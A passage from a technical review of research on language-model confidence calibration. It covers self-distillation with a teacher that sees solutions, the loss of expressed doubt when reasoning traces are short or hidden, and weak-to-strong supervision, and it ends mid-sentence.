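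The same numbers support their reading better if we divide a model's stated doubt (100% minus its confidence) by its error rate. The gap between confidence and accuracy is less informative when confidence is already near 100%, because confidence can hardly rise and any gain in accuracy narrows the gap. Before training, Qwen's stated doubt on science averaged 10.3 points and its error rate was 69.0%, so its doubt was about a seventh of what it should have been. After SDFT, its doubt was 2.8 points and its error rate 50.9%, a ratio of about an eighteenth. The ratio fell in seven of the eight comparisons, though in one of them only marginally. The exception was SDPO on Qwen's science questions, where it rose to a third. Distillation thus made the models more accurate, but it usually reduced their stated doubt by a larger proportion than their error rate.

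It is less clear whether the hidden solution caused this. GRPO uses no teacher, yet its expected calibration error (ECE) was higher than SDPO's in three of the four settings. For Olmo on science, GRPO's ECE was 0.353 and SDPO's was 0.286. Training on correct answers may raise stated confidence even without a teacher that has seen the answer.

Discrimination improved in all four SDPO comparisons, but with SDFT it improved in two and fell in two, possibly because the SDPO teacher sees confidence scores that vary between attempts, while the SDFT teacher always sees 1.0. The fall to 0.085 is based on few answers. All the tool-use accuracies for SDFT are multiples of 1/68, so the test probably had 68 requests, of which the trained Qwen model got 22 wrong. The score would be about 0.085 if only two of those 22 wrong answers had lower confidence than the right answers.

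### Larger models don't state more doubt

Zhang and colleagues repeated the SDFT experiment with Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Mean stated confidence was close to 100% at every size. The larger models were right more often, so the gap between confidence and accuracy could narrow, but only because accuracy rose.

The comparison across model sizes is another reason to suspect that students copy a number. In the mathematics experiments by Hossain and colleagues, the advantage of seeing the solution on failed attempts fell from 40 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 17 points at 4 billion. If stated confidence reflected the size of the information gap, we might expect it to change with model size too.

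Zhang and colleagues call the pattern the "Scaling Law of Miscalibration", which overstates their evidence. They fit no formula, and their test of 12 leading models from early 2026 or earlier includes clear exceptions. Claude Opus 4.6's average stated confidence and accuracy were both 83.8%, and GPT-5.2 was slightly underconfident. The other ten were overconfident, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 99.7% confidence and 71.9% accuracy. Developers train these models in many undisclosed ways, so the scores can't show that distillation is responsible for the overconfidence.

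### Giving the teacher less of the answer

Developers could reduce the information gap by changing what the teacher sees. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of self-distillation, concludes that the harm comes from the kind of privileged information used, and that information that presupposes the solution is the riskiest. Liu and colleagues replace the solution with a similar solved problem, so the teacher still has to work out the answer. They also switch to reverse KL wherever the student is less certain than the teacher. Together, the changes raised scores on competition mathematics by up to 4.3 points over ordinary self-distillation.

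The hidden solution may not need to be right for self-distillation to improve accuracy. Hossain and colleagues trained on the student's successful attempts and usually showed the teacher one of the student's unsuccessful attempts. Accuracy still rose by 3.2 to 3.8 points over the untrained models. If some of the benefit of self-distillation doesn't depend on the answer, developers might be able to keep that benefit without a teacher whose certainty comes from an answer key. But these experiments measured accuracy and entropy and did not measure the students' stated confidence.

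### Replacing the number the student copies

Zhang and colleagues keep the solution and change the confidence score. Their method, calibration-aware on-policy distillation (CaOPD), works as follows.

1. The student answers a question $K$ times without seeing the solution, and a verifier marks each answer right or wrong.
2. The share of right answers becomes the confidence target.
3. The student writes an answer for training, and the program replaces the confidence stated at the end with the target.
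4. The program writes the same number over the confidence in the teacher's context, where it would often be 1.0.
5. Student and teacher both score the revised text, and training proceeds as before.

Suppose the student answers $K = 8$ times and gets five right. The target is 5/8 = 0.625, so the training text ends with "Confidence: 0.625". A student that stated 62.5% on all eight answers would have a Brier score of 0.234, compared with 0.375 if it stated 100%. The reasoning comes before the number, so replacing the number doesn't change what the student learns from the teacher about how to solve the problem. The program draws new answers during training, so the target rises as the student improves.

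With $K = 1$, the target would be 1 in five out of eight cases and 0 in the other three. A student that imitates such text would learn that "1.0" is the most likely ending, so a user who takes its most probable output would see total confidence every time. Zhang and colleagues found that students remained overconfident with $K$ of 4 or less, and that values above 8 added little.

CaOPD sets one target per question, so a right and a wrong answer to the same question both get 0.625. The student therefore learns to recognize which questions it tends to get wrong, but not which of its answers to a given question are wrong.

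It improved the gap, ECE and strict pairwise ranking in every comparison.

| Model and task | Method | Overconfidence gap, without → with CaOPD | ECE, without → with | Strict pairwise ranking, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, science | SDFT | +48.1 → −11.8 points | 0.486 → 0.266 | 0.387 → 0.599 |
| Qwen, tools | SDFT | +32.0 → −0.7 | 0.321 → 0.228 | 0.085 → 0.555 |
| Olmo, science | SDFT | +43.0 → +8.1 | 0.429 → 0.176 | 0.397 → 0.568 |
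| Olmo, tools | SDFT | +30.5 → +17.0 | 0.304 → 0.177 | 0.503 → 0.580 |
| Qwen, science | SDPO | +12.9 → −3.3 | 0.157 → 0.141 | 0.571 → 0.669 |
| Qwen, tools | SDPO | +31.1 → −5.7 | 0.298 → 0.133 | 0.504 → 0.573 |
| Olmo, science | SDPO | +31.9 → +22.7 | 0.286 → 0.241 | 0.505 → 0.654 |
| Olmo, tools | SDPO | +30.5 → +11.0 | 0.314 → 0.180 | 0.494 → 0.562 |

Accuracy never fell by more than 0.4 points. In one example, a user asked for the text of Proverbs 18:24, and two versions of the model each made a faulty tool call with extra settings the user hadn't requested. The ordinary SDFT model's stated confidence was 100%, and the CaOPD model's was 10%.

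Qwen's tool use had a gap of only −0.7 points because its errors in confidence nearly cancelled out. Its ECE of 0.228 shows that it was still far too confident on some requests and far too doubtful on others. CaOPD can also overcorrect. The 0.6-billion-parameter model was right about 58% of the time but stated roughly 30% confidence. That is underconfidence of nearly 30 points, although Zhang and colleagues call it a faithful reflection of the model's limits.

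The comparison also included two reinforcement learning methods, RLCR and CAR, that reward calibration as well as correct answers. With Qwen on science questions, RLCR reached 65.8% accuracy and CAR 61.6%, against 80.3% for CaOPD. Most of that lead comes from SDPO, the method CaOPD builds on, which reached 80.6% without any calibration step. GRPO, which scored 74.5% on the same questions, is a fairer baseline for judging how much the calibration reward reduces accuracy. Across the four settings, RLCR was 3.8 to 8.7 points less accurate than GRPO. On science, RLCR was about as well calibrated as CaOPD, with an ECE of 0.143 against 0.141 for Qwen and 0.229 against 0.241 for Olmo, but CaOPD had the better Brier score and discrimination in all four settings.

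### New domains and missing verifiers

Zhang and colleagues describe what CaOPD teaches as a general skill of judging one's own uncertainty, but their results on new domains support this only in part. When they trained Qwen on tool use and tested it on science, CaOPD's ECE was 0.358, compared with 0.599 for SDFT and 0.587 for the untrained model, but its discrimination was no better than SDFT's. When they trained it on science and tested it on tool use, the benefit almost disappeared. The CaOPD model stated 95.4% confidence with 64.7% accuracy, and its ECE of 0.307 was barely below the untrained model's 0.324.

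Zhang and colleagues also trained models on one domain and then the other. After training on science and then tool use, Qwen with SDFT had a strict pairwise ranking score of zero on tool use, while Qwen with CaOPD scored 0.510. Each model was tested on the domain it had learned last, so the results show that CaOPD still works as a second round of training. They don't show that a model stays calibrated on what it learned first, although Zhang and colleagues say that CaOPD prevents "calibration forgetting".

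CaOPD needs a way to tell right answers from wrong ones during training. SDPO already uses a verifier and several attempts per question, so CaOPD adds little computation. SDFT normally draws one attempt per question, so CaOPD adds $K$ more. After training, the student can state its confidence without the verifier or repeated sampling.

When no verifier exists, Zhang and colleagues propose generating a reference answer from the teacher, which has seen the solution, and counting how many of the student's answers agree with it. If the student gives the same wrong answer eight times, a vote among its own answers would suggest 100% confidence, but none of the eight would agree with the reference. For Qwen with SDFT, this worked nearly as well as a verifier. ECE was 0.271 with the reference and 0.266 with the verifier on science, and 0.240 and 0.228 on tool use. However, both tasks have clear right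 answers, and the teacher had them in its prompt. Open-ended work such as giving advice or writing an essay would be a harder test, because two good answers may disagree and the teacher's reference may be wrong.

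## What does a learner lose when the supervisor's reasoning is short or hidden?

A finished solution usually omits the failed attempts, the doubt the solver expressed along the way, and some of the steps, so a learner that copies finished solutions doesn't see them.

One competition problem is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the two row numbers add up to 999 and the three column numbers add up to 99. One model worked out that the two digits in each column must add up to 9. It tried other sums, ruled them out, double-checked, and then found that the top row must add up to 8, which leaves 45 ways. Another version of the same model had learned from a teacher that could see the solutions. It went straight from the sums of 9 to 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 and missed the condition on the top row.

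Both answers come from *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, in which Jeonghye Kim and colleagues at Microsoft Research and elsewhere study what happens when a student imitates reasoning that no longer expresses uncertainty.

Developers have long suspected that a model learns too little from answers alone. The models Gudibande and colleagues studied in 2023 had learned from ChatGPT's replies, which contain little of the reasoning behind them. That year, Mukherjee and colleagues at Microsoft trained a model called Orca on GPT-4's explanations as well as its answers, because they thought earlier imitation models had learned a large model's style without its reasoning. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) cites that work as one of the origins of distillation from reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its answer. Some student models trained this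 way have since matched their teachers at a fraction of the cost, which gives developers a commercial reason to hide their models' traces.

### What a solution does to the teacher's reasoning

Kim and colleagues first measured how a model's reasoning changes when it can see a solution. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on traces from its much larger R1. They picked 100 math problems that this model solves between an eighth and half of the time, and counted the uses of ten words that often signal doubt, such as "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check". The last column is calculated from the two before it.

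| What the model saw besides the problem | Accuracy | Tokens per response | Doubt markers per response | Doubt markers per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| A solution without its reasoning trace | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A response written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| The full solution, including its trace | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

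With the full solution in view, responses were seven times shorter and contained a third as many doubt markers per thousand tokens. The fall in doubt markers per response, from 182.5 to 8.8, was therefore due more to shorter responses than to a change in tone.

The second row is surprising. A solution without its trace, a write-up of about 640 tokens, raised accuracy from 30% to 78%, but the model's reasoning was still almost full length and contained almost as much doubt. The doubt disappeared only when the model had a complete line of reasoning to follow.

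### Correct solutions that made the student worse

Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model on 800 of its own correct responses, written unaided in one version and with the full solution provided in the other. They tested both fine-tuned models on four sets of mathematics problems. The hardest sets were AIME24 and AIME25, from a demanding American competition.

| Training | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH500 |
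|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 37.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| 800 unaided responses | 51.0% | 40.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
| 800 responses written with the solution in view | 20.2% | 12.7% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

Every training response had the right answer, so wrong answers can't explain the loss. Training on the unaided responses did little harm, so fine-tuning on 800 examples isn't enough to cause it. But the two sets differ in length as well as in doubt. The guided responses averaged about 2,000 tokens and the unaided ones about 12,000, so the student trained on guided responses saw much less reasoning and learned to write less of it. A guided response may also contain steps that seem obvious only to someone who knows where the solution is going.

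On-policy self-distillation caused similar damage. Kim and colleagues used SDPO, the method that usually raised stated confidence in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Accuracy on AIME24 fell by 40.7% for the DeepSeek model, 12.1% for Qwen3-8B and 45.9% for Qwen3-1.7B. Ordinary reinforcement learning (GRPO) raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 54.7% to 56.0%. That model's loss under SDPO was smaller when the teacher saw solutions without their traces. Kim and colleagues suggest that small models may depend more on expressed doubt. But the DeepSeek model, which has 7 billion parameters, lost nearly as much as Qwen3-1.7B, so size doesn't explain the pattern well.

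These experiments kept the teacher fixed. When the teacher changed along with the student, responses shrank more sharply and accuracy fell further, probably because of a feedback loop in which a more confident student becomes a more confident teacher.

### Missing doubt or missing length?

To test whether the loss of doubt causes the loss of accuracy, Kim and colleagues penalized doubt markers during GRPO. In reinforcement learning, a token's advantage is a number that determines whether training makes the token more or less likely. They capped the advantage of every doubt marker at −0.5, even in correct responses, so training always made those words less likely. Accuracy fell, though less than under SDPO.

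This is good evidence that discouraging these words can do harm. It doesn't isolate the effect of removing doubt, because the responses also became shorter. Words like "check" and "alternatively" often introduce a test of the result or a new approach, so the penalty probably removed some of these tests and approaches too.

In a companion study, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the same team told five models to "proceed directly without expressing uncertainty or doubt". They collected 800 correct responses from each model and fine-tuned it on its own responses. AIME24 has 30 problems, so the published percentages correspond to these counts.

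| Model | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 15 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 24 | 13 |

All five models got worse, and none had seen a solution, so the damage doesn't require privileged context. But the first three declines were only a few problems each. The largest model's score before training varied from 50% to 80% depending on the sampling settings, and the comparison uses 80%. Kim and colleagues say the training responses differed from the models' natural reasoning only in the absence of doubt, but they don't report how long the responses were. The models were instructed to proceed directly, which probably shortened their responses. Keeping only the problems a model solved under this instruction may also have favored easy ones.

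Adding a doubtful remark separates the effect of doubt from that of length more cleanly, because the remark is only a few words long. Kim and colleagues took failed attempts by two Qwen3 base models, cut them off partway and added a remark such as "Wait, is that correct?" before letting the model continue. About 15% of the attempts then reached the right answer. Some attempts cut early would have recovered without the remark, but almost none cut 90% of the way through did, so recoveries that late were due to the remark itself. They tested only failed attempts, so we don't know how many correct ones the remark would have spoiled.

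The doubt a reasoning model expresses is often misplaced. When four reasoning models expressed doubt without any visible error, GPT-5 judged them to be on a wrong path in only 24% of cases on average. Kim and colleagues argue that even such an unreliable signal is useful, since a model that waits for an obvious contradiction will miss errors that never produce one.

Three further results from the self-distillation study help to separate doubt from length:

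- Doubt markers fell 30 to 40 times as much as the average word. This says less than it seems to, because most words in a vocabulary are rare, and any common word would fall by far more than the average when responses shrink.
- At doubt markers, the teacher and the student disagreed 1.9 to 6.8 times as much as at the average token, and most of all at "Hmm". This comparison doesn't depend on the length of the response, so it is better evidence that the teacher discourages doubt in particular.
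- Asking the teacher to include as much uncertainty as possible raised its doubt markers from 4.7 to 10.1 per thousand tokens. The student did slightly better than with the ordinary prompt but still lost much of its accuracy.

The last result is evidence against the idea that words of doubt help the student by themselves. A teacher that has the solution can write "maybe" on request, but it has no real alternative to explore. Doubt probably helps mainly when it leads to a check or another attempt. If so, the student needs to see what followed the doubt too.

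### Where shorter reasoning helped

Concise training isn't always harmful. SDPO outperformed GRPO in science and tool use with much shorter responses, and Hübotter and colleagues also found that it led in coding. According to Kim and colleagues, whether concise training does harm depends on task coverage, meaning how many kinds of problem the training includes and how far the test goes beyond them.

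The chemistry data contain 2,400 questions of only six kinds, such as balancing a reaction or calculating a molecular weight, and the test questions are of the same kinds. The 131 coding problems are used for both training and testing, although the test adds hidden cases. In mathematics, the model trained on about 14,000 varied problems and was then tested on competitions it had not seen. A student that repeatedly sees the same six kinds of question can learn a direct method for each, so it has little need for doubt.

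To test this account, they trained Qwen3-8B, with its long reasoning mode switched off, on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training problems, with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO even on the training problems. On unseen problems from AIME24 and MATH500, GRPO improved as the number of training problems grew. SDPO lowered scores most when there were few training problems, and its students still scored below the untrained model even with the full set. Training on fewer problems also removed more expressions of doubt from the responses.

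So the harm seems to depend on how much the test differs from the training problems. Difficulty matters too, since the full set raised this model's accuracy on the easier AMC23 from 67% to 73% but lowered it on AIME24 from 25% to 23%. The comparison between chemistry and mathematics is weaker evidence, because the two subjects also differ in the length of a typical derivation. A more direct test would be to train a student on five of the six kinds of chemistry question and test it on the sixth.

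If the account is right, a student trained on concise solutions will show no problem in any test that resembles its training. Its developers may discover that it doesn't express uncertainty when it should only after users bring new kinds of problems.

### From accuracy to confidence

The two studies by Kim and colleagues measure accuracy, response length, word counts and token entropy. They don't compare confidence with accuracy, so the claim that students trained on terse reasoning become miscalibrated is an inference. The fall in entropy under SDPO doesn't settle whether they do, because it occurred in the DeepSeek model (from 0.378 to 0.248) but hardly at all in Qwen3-8B without long reasoning. Low entropy also doesn't show that confidence in the final answer is justified, since in an example from the companion study entropy fell at similar rates in correct and incorrect solutions.

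Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, itself a student of R1, answer factual questions, and used GPT-4.1 to edit its reasoning traces. They then asked the model for an answer and a stated confidence based on the edited trace. In one version they removed or rephrased the expressions of doubt. In another they removed abandoned attempts and changes of direction, leaving only the steps that supported the final answer. The table gives expected calibration error (ECE) and discrimination (AUROC) on two sets of questions, of which NonambigQA is the harder.

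| Trace | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without expressed doubt | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without abandoned attempts | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No reasoning at all | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Accuracy hardly changed as long as some reasoning remained, so the differences come from confidence. Without expressed doubt, the model became overconfident but still separated right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA it almost always stated 95% or 65% confidence, and the answers at 65% were mostly wrong. Rescaling could correct much of this overconfidence. Without abandoned attempts, both calibration and discrimination got worse, and on TriviaQA the calibration error was slightly higher than with no reasoning at all. Losing the abandoned attempts, which a finished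 solution leaves out, therefore did more harm than losing the expressions of doubt.

The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of abandoned attempts, because removing one also shortens the trace and removes any doubt expressed in it. Yoon and colleagues also didn't train a model on the edited traces, so the experiment shows how a model uses its own reasoning to judge an answer, but not what a student would learn from such reasoning. Still, a student that has learned to write solutions without abandoned attempts will have text like the edited traces in its context when it states its confidence.

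Yoon and colleagues tried adding doubt without substance, by putting "Wait" at the end of the reasoning and making the model continue, but this did not reliably improve calibration either. A learner can, however, become better calibrated when it sees a supervisor's reasoning. Putting three examples of R1-Distill's reasoning in the prompt improved calibration in ordinary chat models. For Zhipu's GLM-4-32B, ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, while accuracy rose only from 78.3% to 80.0%.

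### A student that answers as readily as its teacher

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested what students learn from R1's full traces. DeepSeek had trained the students on 800,000 examples, 600,000 of them with long reasoning. The table compares the 32-billion-parameter student with R1 and with an ordinary chat model built from the same base model as the student. GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and the last two tests consist of factual questions.

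| Test | Chat model: accuracy, ECE | Student: accuracy, ECE | R1: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 9.7%, 0.752 | 65.7%, 0.240 | 68.0%, 0.136 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 39.4%, 0.411 | 62.6%, 0.217 | 68.7%, 0.082 |
| SimpleQA | 5.3%, 0.623 | 7.3%, 0.702 | 29.7%, 0.324 |
| FreshQA | 35.2%, 0.438 | 36.3%, 0.483 | 53.5%, 0.299 |

In mathematics and science, the student came close to the accuracy of its teacher, R1, and was much better calibrated than the chat model. On factual questions, it gained little accuracy and its calibration was worse. Across the two factual tests, the chat model declined to answer 2,492 questions, R1 declined 81, and the student declined 76. The student answered about as often as R1, but on SimpleQA it was right only a quarter as often.

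On the questions that the chat model declined but the student attempted, the student was right 3.7% of the time with an ECE of 0.717, which implies an average stated confidence of roughly 75%. Gao's argument predicts this overconfidence from a knowledge gap, and seeing the supervisor's complete reasoning didn't prevent it. But the student may have attempted these questions because it never learned to refuse, since DeepSeek trained it from the base model rather than the chat version.

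Yoon and colleagues compared the same two models on TriviaQA and found the opposite, with an ECE of 0.042 for the student and 0.129 for the chat model. The two comparisons used different prompts, and their questions also differed in difficulty. The student got 73% of the TriviaQA questions right, and on such questions it can often test a candidate answer against related facts that it knows. On SimpleQA it usually knows neither the answer nor any related facts it could use to test a candidate.

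Longer reasoning can worsen calibration in such cases. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, asked models how confident experts are in statements about climate and health. Larger reasoning budgets made the models more overconfident. Reasoning models judged expert confidence correctly for 48.7% of the statements, while models that could search for evidence reached 89.3%.

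Seeing a trace can therefore help a learner with a skill gap, but it helps much less with a knowledge gap. Reasoning models also still generally state high confidence, mostly between 90% and 100% in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), although Michael and colleagues found that reasoning models' confidence tracked correctness more closely than other models' did.

### How much can a small model learn from a long trace?

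A small learner may not be able to use the full trace even when it is shown. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports on ten students fine-tuned on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. The long traces came from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, and the short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model of the same size. These are the average scores of the Qwen students on five mathematics tests.

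| Student's parameters | Trained on long traces | Trained on short traces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short traces, and larger ones did better with long traces. The Llama students showed the same switch between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The long and short traces came from different teachers, so length may not be the only cause. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 45.9 when trained on one long trace for every four short ones, higher than with either kind alone.

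Li and colleagues also looked at which tokens changed most in rank after training on long traces or on a large teacher's traces. These were mostly stylistic, such as "wait", "But" and "Let". A small student may therefore learn to output "wait" without learning to find the error, just as an earlier model trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its tone but not its knowledge.

The limit depends on more than size, though. A 1.5-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics had much less trouble with long traces than a general model of the same size, so part of the problem is missing knowledge. DeepSeek's own 1.5-billion-parameter student, which started from a model specialized in mathematics and was trained on far more traces, solved 20 to 30% of AIME24 problems in tests by Kim and colleagues.

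They also found that a student must be somewhat ready to express doubt before it can learn to do so from a few examples. They fine-tuned several models on 800 public traces in which "wait" appears 77 times per response on average. Three models improved, by up to 2.6 times, while others with similar starting scores got much worse. Before fine-tuning, the three that improved already gave words like "Wait" a reasonable probability in the places where the traces used them.

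When such training works, the student can adjust its doubt to its own ability. On AIME24, DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student wrote "wait" 75% more often and "perhaps" 235% more often than the 14-billion-parameter one, although both had learned from the same supervisor. Part of the difference may come from the small model's longer responses. But a difference is also to be expected because doubt in a trace usually follows something written there, such as a result that looks odd, so the student can learn when to doubt. A hedge in a finished answer depends on what the supervisor knew, which the student can't see.

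### Traces that leave out steps, or the truth

A trace can also be visible but too brief for a weaker model to use. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models the beginnings of correct traces from 12 open reasoning models and measured how often they could finish the problem. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12, solved 81% of the problems, but its traces ranked eleventh in usefulness. Across all 12 models, usefulness correlated negatively with accuracy (−0.39) and positively with trace length (+0.68).

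Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the four most accurate models and its traces ranked first for usefulness, so Roytburg and colleagues' conclusion that the strongest models' traces are the least useful is too broad. They also didn't train the small models on the traces. But their result shows that a trace sufficient for the model that wrote it may skip steps that a weaker model needs.

With many commercial models, a learner can't see the reasoning trace. Roytburg and colleagues left GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models out of their comparison because the developers publish only summaries of the reasoning. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that student models learn less from answers and summaries than from detailed reconstructions of the missing reasoning. A summary may keep the main steps, but it will probably leave out failed attempts and passing doubts.

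Even a complete trace may not show how the model reached its answer. In one of the guided responses that Kim and colleagues used for training, the model had the full solution to a chess problem in its prompt. It still began with "Hmm" and said it would break the problem down, as though it had to work out the answer. A student trained on this text learns from a quick, smooth derivation that doesn't show the model was given the solution.

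A reasoning trace can also omit information about the model's reliability that is present in its internal activity. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, a probe that reads this activity just before the answer had an expected calibration error (ECE) 5 to 38 times lower than that of the model's stated confidence on factual questions. A student that copies such a model's reasoning word for word still learns the stated confidence, which is the worse-calibrated estimate.

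## What happens to confidence when the supervisor is weaker than the learner?

Gao's argument also works in reverse, so we should expect a learner that knows more than its supervisor to hedge too much. People who train AI systems may increasingly be the weaker party, because they will have to judge work they can't fully check. Researchers can study the problem now by using small models to supervise large ones, an approach that Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, including Gao, introduced in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023).

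### Small models supervising large ones

Burns and colleagues first fine-tune a small model on true labels and have it label new questions. They then fine-tune a large pretrained model, the student, on these weak labels. Finally, they fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels, which gives a ceiling for what the student could have achieved. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

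$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

In one example, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which labeled 56.6% of photos correctly. A much stronger vision model reached 64.2% when it learned from AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when it learned from true labels. With AlexNet's labels, the stronger model therefore recovered 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap between AlexNet's accuracy and its own accuracy with true labels, a "performance gap recovered" (PGR) of 41.5%.

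The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language tasks (converted to yes-or-no questions), on chess puzzles, and on predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people would prefer. Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every case. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model has already learned a lot about such tasks in pretraining, so the supervisor only has to bring out that knowledge. The largest students often recovered more than half of the gap on the language tasks, but students usually recovered only about 10% on the ChatGPT task.

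### What weak labels teach a student about confidence

Burns and colleagues measured the students' accuracy but not their calibration, though we can roughly predict it. On the language tasks, the weak labels were the supervisor's probabilities rather than plain answers, and those probabilities were typically well calibrated.

Suppose a supervisor answers yes-or-no questions, always assigns 70% probability to its chosen answer, and is right 70% of the time. One student can recognize the right answer but can't predict where the supervisor goes wrong. The labels assign the right answer an average probability of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, so this student learns to choose the right answer every time, but with only 58% confidence. Another student can predict the supervisor's mistakes and learns to reproduce them, so it ends up with 70% confidence and 70% accuracy, like its supervisor.

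The most successful method on the language tasks was an auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the student for trusting its own prediction over the weak label. In effect, it replaces the label with a mixture:

$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\,f_w + \alpha\,\hat{f}$$

Here $f_w$ is the probability that the supervisor gives to "yes", and $\hat{f}$ is 1 if the student leans toward "yes" and 0 if it leans toward "no". The weight $\alpha$ rises to 0.75 for the largest students.

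If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 30% and the student gives it 80%, ordinary training pulls the student down to 30%, so it changes its answer. The confidence loss instead puts a weight of 0.25 on the supervisor's probability and 0.75 on the student's own answer, treated as certain. The target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, and the student keeps its answer. This helps a lot when the student is right and the supervisor is wrong. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median performance gap recovered (PGR) rose from about 25% to nearly 80%.

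But the confidence loss sharpens the student's confidence whether or not the student knows better than the supervisor. With $\alpha$ at 0.75, the target for the student's preferred answer is always at least 75%, even if the student is almost undecided. The table applies this to the two students above and also shows what they would learn from plain answers.

| Training signal | Student that corrects the mistakes (100% accuracy) | Student that copies the mistakes (70% accuracy) |
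|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's plain answers | 70% confidence, gap of −30 points | 100% confidence, gap of +30 points |
| Supervisor's probabilities | 58%, −42 | 70%, 0 |
| Probabilities with the confidence loss | 89.5%, −10.5 | 92.5%, +22.5 |

The confidence loss removes most of the first student's underconfidence but makes the second overconfident. A real student corrects some mistakes and copies others, so its average gap between confidence and accuracy could be near zero even though its confidence is wrong on both kinds of question.

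The method doesn't always improve accuracy much either. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training, and *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found only a slight gain in a later test. That study got consistently better results with reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of student and supervisor in the loss. When used alone, reverse cross-entropy is lowest when the student is completely certain of the supervisor's preferred answer, so this gain in accuracy may also come with inflated confidence.

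### Why students come to copy mistakes

Whether a student corrects mistakes or copies them depends partly on how long it trains. Burns and colleagues found that when the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires true labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) reports the same pattern in an analysis of small image networks. With plenty of data, the student corrects the labels early, but training too long can undo some of the gain.

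Students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions and the student gives the same answer on 85, the student must have copied at least 15 of the 30 mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they have more capacity to learn them.

The kind of mistake the supervisor makes also matters. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same error rate but different kinds of errors. When they flipped labels at random, students often kept improving throughout training, because the errors had no pattern to learn, but students quickly learned to repeat the mistakes when the flipped labels were those of the longest questions. In an extreme test, they wrote the supervisor's verdict into every question, which made it trivial to copy. Average PGR fell from about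 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains when a student corrects its supervisor. Suppose a rule labels every review that contains "incredible" as positive. A student that only counts words can reproduce this rule exactly, including its mistakes. A student that represents meaning will treat a negative review containing "incredible" much like other negative reviews, most of which have correct labels. It can't learn the mistake without also getting some of those other reviews wrong, so it tends to correct the label.

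A supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to how much a student will learn from it. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, construct two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5. The student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other, depending on whether it can represent the supervisors' largest errors.

Human supervisors may be unusually easy to copy. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from human text. Such a model could reproduce human mistakes along with human knowledge, and would then resemble the student in the right-hand column.

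### How far can a student's calibration drift from its supervisor's?

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a theorem that relates the two. Let $d$ be the average KL divergence between the supervisor's predictions and the student's. Then

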